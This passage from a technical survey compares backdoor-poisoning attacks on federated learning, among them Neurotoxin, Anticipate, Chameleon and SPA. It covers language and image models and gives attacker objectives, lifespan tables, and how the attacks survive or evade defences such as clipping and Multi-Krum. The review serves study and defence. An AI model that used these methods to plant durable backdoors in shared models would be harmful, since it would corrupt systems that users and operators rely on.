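The attacker first estimates the next honest update. Zhang and colleagues use the previous round's combined update, $g$, for this. Let $H$ be the set of parameters in which $g$ has its largest absolute values, for instance the top 5%. With a slight change of notation, the attacker then looks for the update $\Delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\Delta} \; \mathcal{L}(w_t + \Delta;\, \hat{D}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta_i = 0 \text{ for all } i \in H, \quad \lVert \Delta \rVert \leq \tau$$

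Here $\hat{D}$ is the poisoned data, the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the model's outputs on $\hat{D}$ are from those the attacker chose, and $\tau$ is the server's norm bound. In practice, the attacker trains as usual but projects the gradient away from the coordinates in $H$ by setting it to zero there at every step.

Take a model with five parameters and an attacker who excludes the two that moved most:

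| Parameter | Honest update, last round | Backdoor update without the restriction | Backdoor update with the restriction | Honest update, next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 | −0.80 |
| 2 | −0.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.02 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.01 |
| 4 | −0.40 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.35 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.02 |

Parameters 1 and 4 account for more than 99% of the squared length of the last honest update. Suppose for simplicity that the backdoor update enters the model undiluted. Without the restriction, the next honest round moves the attacker's change to parameter 1 from 0.60 to −0.20 and the change to parameter 4 from 0.50 to 0.15. With the restriction, the attacker's changes of 0.30, −0.20 and 0.10 become 0.34, −0.19 and 0.08, so the backdoor is almost intact.

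The restriction also has a drawback for the attacker. In this example, parameters 1 and 4 made up 81% of the squared length of the attacker's own update, and without them its length falls from 0.87 to 0.37. The attacker can scale the remainder up to the norm bound, but still loses the two parameters that would have helped the backdoor most.

### Measured lifespans

Zhang and colleagues tested Neurotoxin on ten tasks: next-word prediction with two models, sentiment analysis of tweets and film reviews, and six image tasks. In the standard setup, described earlier, one of the ten devices in every attack round was compromised. The pools ranged from 1,000 to 8,000 devices, and the attacks lasted 40 to 250 rounds.

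"Neurotoxin: Durable Backdoors in Federated Learning" examines the smaller next-word model most closely. After 40 rounds of attack, Neurotoxin, which excluded the top 5% of parameters, had a 50%-lifespan three to six times as long as the ordinary backdoor's. It lasted 67 rounds for sentences about people in a place, 70 for skin colour and 54 for roads. After 100 rounds of attack, the advantage was smaller. Neurotoxin's 50%-lifespans were then 235, 173 and 173 rounds, in the same order, or 4.3, 1.6 and 1.1 times as long as the ordinary backdoor's.

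The choice of how many parameters to exclude matters a great deal. These are the 50%-lifespans after 80 rounds of attack:

| Share of parameters excluded | "People in [place] are" | "[Skin colour] people are" | "Roads in [place] are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 78 | 124 |
| 1% | 131 | 120 | 302 |
| 3% | 122 | 187 | 292 |
| 5% | 197 | 123 | 235 |
| 15% | 132 | 22 | 51 |
| 25% | 49 | 4 | 24 |
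| 45% | 6 | 1 | 16 |

The backdoor lasts longest when Neurotoxin excludes between 1% and 5% of the parameters, the ones that honest updates change most. Beyond that range, its lifespan collapses because the attacker can no longer find a good backdoor in the parameters that remain. The other parameters can therefore hold a backdoor only if the attacker keeps most of the network available. Confining the backdoor to the parameters that honest updates change least would fail.

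On CIFAR-10, with one class relabelled as another, Neurotoxin increased the backdoor's lifespan from 116 rounds to either 279 or 405, as the paper gives both figures. On CIFAR-100, the lifespan rose from 943 rounds to 1,723. In a next-word test with 100 devices per round, 150 rounds of attack gave a lifespan of 154 rounds instead of 56. But Neurotoxin helped little with GPT-2 and with film reviews, where the ordinary attack already worked very well.

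Zhang and colleagues also measured how sensitive the backdoor was to small changes in the model. They used the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. A high value means that a small change in the worst direction quickly damages the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, Neurotoxin lowered the value from 899 to 210. This supports the claim that the backdoor can tolerate changes elsewhere in the network, although the eigenvalue measures sensitivity only close to the poisoned model.

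A server can counter Neurotoxin by applying only the largest coordinates of each round's combined update, because the attack avoids those coordinates. In a test on Reddit posts, this weakened the attack but did not stop it.

### Choosing parameters by their history or their layer

*PerDoor* (Alam, Sarkar and Maniatakos, 2022) replaced the single previous update with a longer record. Each time the server selects the attacker's client, the client saves the model. The attacker computes how much each parameter varies across the saved copies and places the backdoor in parameters that vary little and also contribute little to the main task. In the paper's image classifier, about 4 million of the 9.76 million parameters met both conditions.

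In PerDoor, the attacker also computes a separate trigger for each picture instead of adding the same mark to all of them. Each trigger is a faint pattern that pushes the current model towards the wrong answer. The attacker then changes each chosen parameter by a tiny amount to strengthen the effect, and submits one boosted update.

PerDoor's reported 10.5-fold persistence is the ratio of its average backdoor accuracy over 5,000 rounds to that of a conventional backdoor, not a ratio of lifespans. The conventional backdoor used a fixed cross in the corner as its trigger, and both backdoors were implanted in a single round in which the attacker was sampled. Since PerDoor's average cannot exceed 100%, the conventional backdoor's average was at most 9.5%. Once a backdoor stops working, each further round lowers its average, so the ratio depends on how many rounds are measured. The ratio was 6.4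 against a conventional attacker who had poisoned the model in every earlier round in which they were sampled.

The choice of parameters explains only part of this advantage. Patterns computed to fool a model can work even if nobody has poisoned it, and they often keep working after the model changes. Alam and colleagues found that their patterns were reasonably persistent even without restricting which parameters the attack changed, and that the restriction made them more persistent. They tested only on CIFAR-10, with the data spread evenly over 100 clients.

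In *SDBA*, a study of language models, Choe, Park and colleagues (2025) first chose which layers to target by implanting a backdoor in one layer at a time and seeing which layers held it best. They then tested whether excluding the most active parameters within those layers helped. The attacker controlled one of ten clients in every attack round.

In a recurrent network, the best choice was to target both the layer that processes each incoming word and the layer that carries context from one word to the next. In the measurements, the backdoor lasted longest when the attacker excluded 80% of the parameters in the word layer and none in the context layer, although according to the paper's discussion, less exclusion helped in the word layer too. Without a defence, the ordinary backdoor's success rate fell below 3% after 36 rounds, Neurotoxin's after 118 and SDBA's after 166.

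The best place for a backdoor in GPT-2 was the first layer of each feed-forward block, which other research links to storing facts. The attack lasted longest there when it excluded no parameters. The 50%-lifespans were 355 rounds for the ordinary backdoor, 391 for Neurotoxin and 565 for SDBA. In this model, the choice of layer mattered much more than avoiding the parameters that honest updates change most. Choe and colleagues suggest that honest updates do not easily overwrite a backdoor in such a large network, which would also explain why Neurotoxin helped little in Zhang and colleagues' GPT-2 test.

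### Rare inputs

An edge-case backdoor uses inputs that are rare in the data, so few honest clients hold correctly labelled examples that would counteract it. Zhang and colleagues took several of these backdoors from *Attack of the Tails* (2020), including photographs of Southwest Airlines planes labelled as trucks and Swedish handwritten sevens labelled as ones.

On CIFAR-10, Neurotoxin still doubled the lifespan of the airline backdoor. On CIFAR-100, each device had almost no relevant data, and the backdoors faded too slowly for Zhang and colleagues to measure a lifespan. In a test with 62 kinds of handwritten characters, Neurotoxin extended the lifespan only slightly, which they again attribute to how little data honest devices had on the attacked inputs. An attacker who targets rare inputs therefore gains less from also targeting parameters that honest updates rarely change. Neurotoxin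 is most useful for common triggers, such as a single word for a skin colour, where it nearly quadrupled the lifespan, to 122 rounds.

The rare-word attack of Yoo and Kwak combines both ideas. The attacker picks word fragments that rarely occur, such as "cf" or "mn", and changes only their embeddings, so that the model gives any text containing them the attacker's chosen label. Honest clients hardly change these embeddings, as in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' tests with rare words, so averaging dilutes the attacker's change but honest updates do little to reverse it.

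The rest of the network keeps changing, and an embedding that worked with an old version may not work with a new one. Yoo and Kwak therefore computed the attacker's changes on several recent models it had received, so that the embedding would work with more than one version. When the task was to sort posts into 20 topics and 1% of clients were compromised, this raised the attack's final success rate from 91% to 98% when clients' data differed most. When their data was more similar, the rate rose from 90% to 92% in one test and from 77% to 87% in another.

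This attack also worked when malicious clients appeared very rarely. On a simpler task, judging whether film reviews are positive, it reached over 90% success after 200 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious. With ten clients per round, that is one malicious appearance every 100 rounds, or about two in the whole run. Yoo and Kwak scheduled these appearances at fixed intervals because 0.1% of their 100 clients is less than one client. On a harder task, writing news headlines, the attack needed 3% to 5% of clients to be malicious.

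Yoo and Kwak used small rounds, so an attacker's client carried a tenth of the weight each time it was sampled. In a production round of 300, it would carry 1/300. Norm bounding then limits the attacker's total push to $\eta\tau MT$, as before. At a server rate of 1, the limit is $0.5\tau$ for an attacker with 1% of clients over 50 rounds, the setting of their main topic-classification test, and $0.3\tau$ for the attacker with 0.01% of a phone pool over 3,000 rounds. If honest training leaves the embedding alone, these pushes add up however far apart they are, so a large pool does not by itself rule the attack out. The comparison is rough because Yoo and Kwak's server also used momentum, which carries part of each update into later rounds, and because 3,000 rounds give the rest of the network much more time to change.

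A backdoor in the embedding of a rare trigger word fades at the same average rate whatever the round size. If one phone in 1,000 has the word in its text, a round of ten includes such a phone only 1% of the time, while a round of 6,500 almost always does. But each phone's update counts for less in the larger round because it is averaged with more others, so the average change to the embedding per round is the same. That change is about a thousandth of what it would be if every phone used the word. The attacker therefore needs a word that is rare in the whole pool.

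Norm bounding barely reduced the attack's final success when the bound was loose enough not to harm the main task. Noise reaches every parameter, including those that honest clients never change, but the attack's success rate was still about 75% when the noise was already hurting the main task. Taking the median of each parameter instead of the average stopped the attack but made training four to five times slower. The median works because most honest clients send almost zero for a rare embedding, so it ignores the few large values. Multi-Krum also prevented the backdoor when fewer than 10% of clients were compromised, but it lowered accuracy on the main task by about 7 percentage points.

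Few users ever produce rare triggers, an objection Choe and colleagues raise against edge-case attacks. A keyboard backdoor triggered by "cf" would affect almost nobody, but in other applications the attacker can supply the trigger. Yoo and Kwak give the example of a news recommender that promotes any article containing the attacker's words.

### What a rarely selected attacker can observe

Neurotoxin needs the last round's combined update, but a selected client receives only the current model. To calculate the update, the attacker also needs the model from the round before, so it must have had a phone in that round too. An attacker who takes part in every round always has both models. The attacker with 1,000 phones in a pool of 10 million and rounds of 300 has both in only 3% of the rounds it joins, or two or three times in 3,000 rounds.

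The rest of the time, the attacker can compare the current model with the last one it received, which is 34 rounds old on average. The difference is the sum of all the updates in between. This could be a better guide than a single round because it depends less on which clients the server selected. But changes in opposite directions cancel out. If honest clients raise a parameter by 0.4 and later lower it by 0.4, the attacker sees no change and may put part of the backdoor there.

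PerDoor reduces this problem by using many saved models, but collecting them takes time. Alam and colleagues used 20 or 30. Each round selected ten of 100 clients, so their one compromised client took part in a tenth of rounds and needed about 300 rounds to collect 30 models. The attacker with 1,000 phones would need about 1,000 rounds to collect 30, provided that its phones share what they receive. If each round selected 5,000 phones, it would need about 76 rounds.

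Few tests have measured how quickly such an estimate goes out of date. The best evidence comes from PerDoor, where the chosen parameters continued to vary less than the others, on average, in the rounds after the attack. That suggests a stable pattern, but every client had similar data, and the average could hide many parameters that began to vary more. When the attacker in Zhang and colleagues' test was absent every other round, the Neurotoxin backdoor's lifespan fell from 70 rounds to 51. This was a smaller proportional loss than the ordinary backdoor's, but each absence lasted only one round.

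The attacker can also make a fresh estimate each time it is selected by training the current model on its own clean data and seeing which parameters change. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) approximates other clients' updates this way for a different attack. The estimate is current, but it reflects the text on a few compromised phones rather than the whole pool. The rare-word attack needs no such estimate. Yoo and Kwak chose their fragments from word counts in a public collection of text, and a word that is rare today will probably still be rare when the server next selects the attacker.

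### Slower implanting

Excluding useful parameters should make each appearance achieve less. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Neurotoxin takes more rounds than the ordinary attack to reach full success, and that its advantage is smaller in short attacks. The shortest attack they report lasted 40 consecutive rounds, the minimum for the ordinary backdoor to reach 100% on all their trigger sentences. The attacker with 1,000 phones would need about 1,350 rounds to appear 40 times, and the backdoor would fade between appearances.

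*DOPA* (2025), a paper on backdoors from a single client, found that Neurotoxin did much worse in a 50-round attack window than Zhang and colleagues had reported. They had given the attacker 100 to 250 rounds in their image tests. When *DOPA* extended the window to 100 rounds, Neurotoxin's success rate improved markedly under several defences. *DOPA* attributes the gap to the window's length, but 40 rounds had been enough in Zhang and colleagues' text experiments, so the task or the defences probably contributed as well.

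A weaker push can still be worthwhile if it lasts longer. In the earlier model with norm bounding, where pushes add up and fade at a constant rate, the backdoor's average strength is roughly proportional to its half-life. If avoiding busy parameters raises the half-life from 20 rounds to 80, the attacker gains as long as each restricted push has more than about a quarter of the effect of an ordinary one. This is a long-run average, so an attacker who appears only a few times before training ends may not benefit.

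The surveillance study *STAIN-FL* suggests that intermittent attacks may suit this method. It confined the backdoor to the least-changed 5% to 25% of parameters, a much stricter rule than excluding the top 5%. At the strictest setting, with plain averaging, the success rate took 250 rounds to settle below 25% after an intermittent attack but only 53 after a continuous one, even though continuous attacks had reached a higher peak (77% on average, compared with 57%). Zhang and colleagues found the opposite, that more attack rounds make a backdoor last longer. However, *STAIN-FL* used only four clients, all present in every round, so the attacker supplied a quarter of the updates in each round it poisoned.

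Later papers that used Neurotoxin as a baseline found smaller benefits than the original paper did. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Neurotoxin was one of the older backdoors that declined gradually against a server that groups similar updates, clips them and adds noise. Choe and colleagues found that clipping combined with Multi-Krum reduced Neurotoxin's 50%-lifespan to zero, although SDBA lasted only 13 rounds under the same defence. In Dai and Li's comparison of network sizes, Neurotoxin barely outlasted the ordinary backdoor in the smaller network and disappeared before it in the larger one.

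## Backdoors trained to survive later honest updates

Neurotoxin uses past updates to estimate which parameters honest clients will change. The Anticipate attack, by Wen and colleagues, goes further by simulating the next few rounds of honest training and adjusting the malicious update until the backdoor still works after them. Most later attacks skip the simulation and change the backdoor itself so that honest training weakens it less.

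### Looking several rounds ahead

An ordinary attacker looks for parameters that produce the backdoor in the current model. With Anticipate, it judges its update by the models that the server will have one, two or more rounds later. Suppose the server averages the clients' models with equal weights, and let $w_a$ be the model the attacker sends. The first average is

$$w_1 = \frac{1}{n}\left(w_a + \sum_{j=1}^{n-1} v_j\right)$$

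where $v_j$ is the model that honest client $j$ sends. Each later model $w_{i+1}$ comes from $w_i$ after a round in which only honest clients take part. The attacker solves

$$\min_{w_a} \; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left[ \mathcal{L}(w_i;\, \hat{D}) + \mathcal{L}(w_i;\, D) \right]$$

Here $\hat{D}$ is the poisoned data, $D$ is the attacker's clean data and $k$ is the number of rounds the attacker looks ahead. The first loss is low when the backdoor works, and the second is low when the model does its normal task well. Every $w_i$ depends on $w_a$, so the attacker can calculate how a small change in what it sends would alter the losses in all $k$ rounds.

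A simplified example shows the trade-off. Let the backdoor's strength be $2x + y$, where $x$ and $y$ are the attacker's changes to two parameters, and let the norm bound require $x^2 + y^2 \leq 1$. Each honest round halves $x$ and leaves $y$ alone. Ignoring dilution, these are the results of three strategies:

| Strategy | $x$ | $y$ | Strength at first | Strength after eight honest rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
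| Maximise the strength now | 0.89 | 0.45 | 2.24 | 0.45 |
| Maximise the total over nine models | 0.41 | 0.91 | 1.73 | 0.92 |
| Leave the first parameter alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Anticipating later honest updates makes the backdoor about a quarter weaker at first, but after eight rounds it is twice as strong as it would otherwise be. The last row corresponds to Neurotoxin, which avoids the parameter that honest clients change most and so starts much weaker.

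The attacker can't run this calculation exactly because it doesn't have the other clients' data. In Wen and colleagues' method, it simulates a smaller group of clients and gives each one a random batch of the attacker's own clean data, with new batches at every optimisation step. The attacker also needs to know the honest clients' learning rate and number of local steps, which it can learn from the instructions sent to its own device. On CIFAR-10, the attack still worked well when the attacker had 100 images and each honest client had 500. Replacing the simulated clients' data with random noise was not good enough.

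Most of the computation goes into calculating the effect of $w_a$ through every simulated training step. With batches of 64 images, five rounds of ten simulated clients fit into 11 gigabytes of graphics memory. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, the attack simulated nine rounds ahead. Looking further ahead implanted the backdoor faster, but success at the end of training was higher with nine rounds than with eleven. Wen and colleagues also tried a much faster version that computes the loss at one randomly chosen future round. It still beat the ordinary attack, though every version took much longer to run than the ordinary attack. They argue that the usual delays of mobile devices would hide the extra time, or that the attacker could use faster hardware.

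### Random appearances under norm bounding

Wen and colleagues designed their main test for an attacker who can't choose which rounds it joins. The server selected 10 of 100 clients per round and limited the length of their updates. The attacker controlled one of the ten in 100 rounds chosen at random from the first 500, and only honest clients trained from the end of round 500 until round 2,000. The attacker wanted the model to label any image with a small added pattern as a ship.

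In the run that Wen and colleagues plot, with data spread unevenly over the clients, the success rate after the attack window was about 65% for Anticipate and 25% for the ordinary attack. The average gap over five runs was smaller. The table shows average success rates in percent, measured from the first attack onwards and from the last attack onwards:

| Task | Attacked rounds | Ordinary, from first | Anticipate, from first | Ordinary, from last | Anticipate, from last |
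|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uneven data | 100 | 47 | 66 | 48 | 74 |
| CIFAR-10, even data | 100 | 57 | 72 | 59 | 81 |
| Next word, Reddit posts | 50 | 14 | 37 | 11 | 31 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 100 | 38 | 51 | 27 | 30 |

The Reddit backdoor made the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious", as in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments. Anticipate roughly tripled its success rate, but the backdoor still failed more often than it worked. In the tweets task, the attacker wanted the model to rate positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. Looking ahead helped implant this backdoor but hardly made it last longer.

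When the attacker appeared in consecutive rounds instead, Anticipate averaged 68% after the last attack on CIFAR-10 with uneven data, and the ordinary attack averaged 64%. Looking ahead therefore helped mostly when there were gaps between the attacker's appearances. Neurotoxin also outlasted the ordinary attack in the random test, but it implanted the backdoor slowly and did worse overall than Anticipate.

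The attacker still controlled a tenth of the sampled clients in a fifth of the rounds, a much larger share than any plausible attacker would have in production. With one compromised client per attacked round, Anticipate worked well in rounds of fewer than 20 clients, but larger rounds required more attacks. Anticipating later updates does not prevent a norm-bounded malicious update from being diluted by the honest ones in its round.

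Anticipate also fails to get past most other defences. Multi-Krum, the median of each parameter, and Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, all protected the model well but noticeably lowered accuracy on the main task. The trimmed mean lowered accuracy less, but it let the backdoor through, although the backdoor did not last as long. Wen and colleagues had designed the attack against norm bounding because industrial systems used that defence.

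### Making backdoor images less like honest ones

Dai and Li found that honest images of the original class ("interferers") weaken a backdoor, while those of the target class ("facilitators") help maintain it. Their attack, Chameleon, therefore trains the model to treat the poisoned images as unlike the interferers and similar to the facilitators.

The attacker trains its local model in two stages. It first trains the encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into a list of numbers representing its features. For image $i$, let $z_i$ be that list, scaled to length 1, and let $S(i)$ be the other images with the same label. Leaving out one weight, the loss for the image is

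$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{|S(i)|} \sum_{s \in S(i)} \ln \frac{e^{z_i \cdot z_s / \kappa}}{\sum_{a \neq i} e^{z_i \cdot z_a / \kappa}}$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. The product $z_i \cdot z_s$ is large when two images have similar features, so training pulls images with the same label together and pushes the rest apart. The attacker has labelled the striped-wall cars as birds. Training therefore moves their features towards those of birds and away from those of ordinary cars. In the second stage, the attacker freezes the encoder and trains only the final classifier.

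The omitted weight, $\beta$, is meant to make the encoder concentrate on images with the target label. The published formula multiplies the fraction inside the logarithm by $\beta$, which only adds a constant to the loss, so it cannot affect training. Dai and Li presumably applied it differently in their experiments, since they report that changing $\beta$ changed the backdoor's durability.

The server selected 10 of 100 clients per round and clipped their updates. The attacker had one client in every round, starting at round 1,800. The table gives backdoor lifespans in rounds, using a threshold of 60% for the airline planes and the trucks and 50% for the rest.

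| Backdoor | Attack rounds in a row | Chameleon | Anticipate | Neurotoxin | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters with a pixel pattern | 60 | 427 | 40 | 336 | 193 |
| CIFAR-10, pixel pattern | 40 | 1,501 | 837 | 1,068 | 912 |
| CIFAR-10, cars with striped walls | 230 | 1,106 | 283 | 216 | 205 |
| CIFAR-10, green cars | 230 | 264 | 20 | 76 | 74 |
| CIFAR-10, airline planes | 230 | 339 | 349 | 75 | 336 |
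| CIFAR-100, trucks with striped walls | 100 | 625 | 623 | 297 | 170 |
| CIFAR-100, bicycles on black | 150 | 661 | 229 | 112 | 133 |

Chameleon helped most with backdoors triggered by features that occur naturally in photographs, such as striped walls. Dai and Li explain that a model easily tells an added pixel pattern from an ordinary image, so a backdoor triggered by one already conflicts less with honest training. They report that Chameleon's backdoors overall lasted 1.2 to 4 times as long as those of earlier attacks, but Anticipate matched it on the trucks and slightly outlasted it on the airline planes.

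The same tests also independently check Anticipate. Dai and Li tested ten backdoors on this network, and Anticipate outlasted the ordinary attack on five of them but did not last as long on the rest. The attacker appeared in every round of the window, the setting in which Wen and colleagues had also seen little benefit from Anticipate.

Chameleon needs images of both the original class and the target class, and a phone may hold few of either. When Dai and Li divided the data less evenly among the clients, the bicycle backdoor's lifespan fell from 661 rounds to 261, although it rose back to 393 in the most uneven division. They suggest that an attacker could collect extra images. Better defences also reduced Chameleon's advantage over the ordinary backdoor. With Krum added to clipping, Chameleon lasted 72 rounds and the ordinary backdoor 57.

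A rarely selected attacker may not benefit from Chameleon. *SPA* tested the attack with one compromised client among 100, which the server selected about ten times in 100 rounds. After those rounds, Chameleon's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 49%, compared with 67% for the ordinary attack. On CIFAR-100, it was 33%, compared with 71%. *SPA* proposes a rival attack and may not have tuned Chameleon as carefully as its inventors did. But Chameleon's original tests used at least 40 consecutive attack rounds, so they could not have revealed a problem that arises when the attacker is selected only about ten times.

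### Training on combinations of trigger parts

The Full Combination Backdoor Attack (FCBA) of Liu and colleagues divides the trigger among several compromised clients. It extends the older distributed attack, in which four clients each train on one quarter of a pixel pattern and the attacker later uses the whole pattern. FCBA uses every combination of parts except the empty one and the complete one. With $m$ parts, this gives

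$$2^m - 2$$

different triggers, or 14 when $m = 4$: four single parts, six pairs and four sets of three. Each trigger goes to a different client. Liu and colleagues argue that the model learns how the parts relate to each other and so forms a more complete picture of the pattern.

The server selected 10 of 100 clients per round. Each of the 14 compromised clients sent one update, multiplied by 100 so that it would replace the model even after averaging. On CIFAR-10, the attack ran from round 314 to round 340, after the model had converged. After another 120 rounds, the backdoor's success rate was 99.5% on handwritten digits, 79.5% on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on traffic signs. These rates were 35, 9 and 57 percentage points higher than those of the older attack.

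Liu and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair by equalising the number of altered pixels. For the digits, each of the 14 FCBA clients poisoned three images per batch with an average of two parts, for a total of 3 × 2 × 14 = 84 parts. Each of the four clients in the older attack poisoned 21 images with one part, which also gives 21 × 1 × 4 = 84. But FCBA still sent more than three times as many boosted updates. Sending more boosted updates made the older attack last longer too, so the combinations account for only part of FCBA's gain.

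A rarely selected attacker would struggle to carry out this plan. The attacker with 1,000 phones in a pool of 10 million would need about 470 rounds of 300 clients to be selected 14 times, and honest training would weaken the early parts before the last ones arrived. Norm bounding would also prevent the hundredfold boost.

### Fitting the trigger to the current model

Chameleon and FCBA use triggers that the attacker picks in advance. In other attacks, the attacker recomputes the trigger from the model it receives each time it is sampled.

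Some earlier attacks optimised the trigger, but only on the compromised client's own model. *A3FL* (2023), by Zhang, Jia and colleagues, found that such a trigger becomes much less effective once the server averages that model with the others. In their attack, the attacker trains a copy of the model to ignore the trigger, then changes the trigger so that it works even on that copy. A trigger that works in this worst case should also withstand honest training, which rarely counteracts it so directly.

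*SPA* begins with a similar search. The attacker starts from random noise and adjusts it until the current model assigns images with the noise to the target class. A second condition requires that target-class images look almost the same to the model with the noise as without it. The attacker then trains its local model to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{utility}}$$

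The first term measures how far the features of triggered images are from those of real images in the target class. The second measures how far the features of clean images have moved from those produced by the model the server sent, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. *SPA* compares two sets of features by projecting them onto many random lines and measuring how differently they are spread along each line. The training never uses the attacker's label directly. Triggered images end up in the target class because the model can no longer distinguish their features from those of that class.

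*SPA* tested both attacks with the single client that appeared about ten times. At the end of the window, A3FL succeeded on 98.9% of CIFAR-10 test images and SPA on 99.9%, compared with 67% for the ordinary attack. Multi-Krum reduced the ordinary attack to 0.4% but left A3FL at 96% and SPA at nearly 100%. Training stopped when the window closed, so these figures measure how well the attacks implanted a backdoor, not how well it survived later honest updates.

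The result of more than 900 rounds above 90% comes from a separate test with three compromised clients and no defence. With three of 100 clients compromised, at least one is sampled in about 27% of rounds. A3FL lasted about as long in that test, while the other attacks declined quickly. *SPA* also reports that the backdoor persisted when a single client attacked in ten consecutive rounds and then took no part in the remaining 900 or more.

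*Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* describes a third attack of this kind, EDBA. It looks for the trigger $\delta$ that makes the model's output on a triggered image as different as possible from its output on the original:

$$\max_{\delta} \; \sum_{x} d\big(f(x + \delta),\, f(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of scores the model gives the classes, and the distance $d$ is large when two lists point in different directions. The attacker then trains the model to give triggered images the target label, with a penalty for moving far from the model the attacker received. Words can't be adjusted by small amounts, so for text the attacker finds the positions in a sentence where a replacement changes the model's output most and puts rare words there.

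In one test of EDBA, the server selected 10 of 200 clients per round, and in every tenth round for 200 rounds, one of those selected was compromised. Participating in those 20 rounds gave the attack a success rate of 95.7% on CIFAR-10 with uneven data and 90.9% on a harder task with 200 classes. The backdoor reported earlier, which lasted more than 1,000 rounds, followed a longer attack window of 400 rounds.

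### Why the fitted triggers last

The SPA and EDBA papers give contradictory explanations for why backdoors fade. *SPA* attributes fading to the model storing the backdoor apart from its normal features, so its attack blends the two. According to the EDBA paper, the backdoor fades because it is too closely tied to the main task, so that attack separates them. Both attacks nevertheless lasted about as long as their tests could show. Both also compute their trigger from the current model, as A3FL does.

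*SPA*'s measurements suggest that the trigger is the main cause. With both terms of the training loss but no trigger optimisation, SPA's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.9% to 68%, almost the same as the ordinary attack's 67%. In the EDBA paper, adding its trigger search to Neurotoxin and A3FL also made their backdoors stronger and longer-lasting.

As with PerDoor, a computed pattern may fool even an unpoisoned model, and *SPA* describes its trigger as exploiting such a weakness, a "natural backdoor". Some of the 900 rounds may therefore reflect how slowly this weakness disappears, and the poisoned updates may contribute less than the success rate suggests. Testing the same trigger on an unpoisoned model would separate the two effects. If it worked there too, client sampling would offer little protection, because the attacker could compute a trigger from the copy of the released model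 on any user's phone without taking part in training.

### What the attacker needs

All six attacks replace the app's normal training with the attacker's own, so they are model poisoning and would not work as designed in Gboard's newer system. Neurotoxin needs the previous round's combined update, but these attacks can work from the model the attacker receives when selected, which suits an attacker who is rarely selected.

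The attacks need different kinds of data. Anticipate needs clean data similar to other clients' data, because the simulated clients train on it. Chameleon needs images of two particular classes. SPA needs some data from the target class, though *SPA* reports success rates above 99% when the data were quite uneven. FCBA has no special requirement, but it failed when the data were extremely uneven. These requirements are probably a small obstacle on a phone, because an attacker who controls the software can supply its own data.

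FCBA depends most on knowledge of the server, because the attacker must choose the right multiplier for its updates. Anticipate requires the attacker to know the honest clients' training settings. *SPA* and the EDBA paper assume that the attacker does not know the aggregation rule or other clients' data.

FCBA adds little computation to ordinary local training. Chameleon adds a training stage, while A3FL, SPA and EDBA search for a trigger before or during training, and Anticipate simulates whole rounds. *SPA* calls the computation A3FL needs a significant practical limitation, and the EDBA paper acknowledges that its own search adds overhead. In production, the attacker would have to finish this work before the server stops accepting updates. A trigger search could start from the previous trigger, as EDBA's does, but Anticipate has to simulate the coming rounds from the new model each time.

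### Lifespans that cannot be compared

The published results look as if they belong on one scale, with 120 rounds for FCBA and more than 1,000 for Chameleon and EDBA. The tests differ too much for that:

| Attack | When the attacker took part | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipate | 100 random rounds of the first 500 | Clipping | Average success of 74% after the last attack |
| Chameleon | 230 rounds in a row from round 1,800 | Clipping | Above 50% until 1,106 rounds later |
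| FCBA | 14 boosted updates after convergence | None | 80% success 120 rounds later |
| SPA | Random selection in rounds 2,000 to 2,100 | None | Above 90% for more than 900 rounds |
| EDBA | The first 400 rounds | Grouping, clipping and noise | Still effective after more than 1,000 rounds |

FCBA's 120 rounds and SPA's 900 only reflect when the measurements stopped. A 90% threshold is much stricter than a 50% one. Anticipate and EDBA attacked early in training, when backdoors usually fade faster, while the other three attacked late.

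The choice of trigger alone can make a backdoor last much longer. In Dai and Li's tests on CIFAR-10, the ordinary attack with a fixed pixel pattern kept its success rate above 50% for 912 rounds after only 40 rounds of attack. That is close to the lifespan *SPA* presents as exceptional, although *SPA* used a higher threshold and spread out the rounds in which the attacker took part.

Comparing attacks within one paper is safer, but the ranking still depends on the setting. *SPA* reports that Multi-Krum cut Chameleon's success on CIFAR-10 to 0.3%, while the EDBA paper reports 98% under the same rule. *SPA* had one compromised client in the pool of 100. The EDBA paper ran its defence tests with a quarter of the clients compromised, which puts an average of 2.5 attackers in each round of ten, and their updates can make one another look less like outliers to the server. Ordinary data poisoning,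 the simplest baseline, was more successful in *SPA*. Without any defence, it reached 67% there with one compromised client, but only 9% in the EDBA paper. *BackFed* (2025) addresses this lack of common test conditions with a standardised benchmark suite for backdoor attacks on federated learning.

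## Untargeted poisoning when attackers appear rarely

An untargeted attacker tries to make the model worse on ordinary inputs. Honest clients train on these inputs, so their updates directly counteract the damage, whereas they do not directly counteract a backdoor with a rare trigger. Shejwalkar and colleagues observe that label flipping can implant a backdoor even in a defended system, but does not affect overall accuracy even in an undefended one.

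Shejwalkar and colleagues also claim more broadly that cross-device training is inherently robust to untargeted poisoning, because the server selects such a small fraction of the clients that many rounds contain no attacker. They disagree with earlier papers that a single compromised client can keep a model from converging under plain averaging, saying this is incorrect for production systems.

### Accuracy losses in three simulations

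They tested the claim on FEMNIST, CIFAR-10 and Purchase, a task of sorting shoppers into 100 classes based on 600 yes-or-no features. FEMNIST has 3,400 writers, and the researchers split each writer's data into ten parts to get a larger pool of clients.

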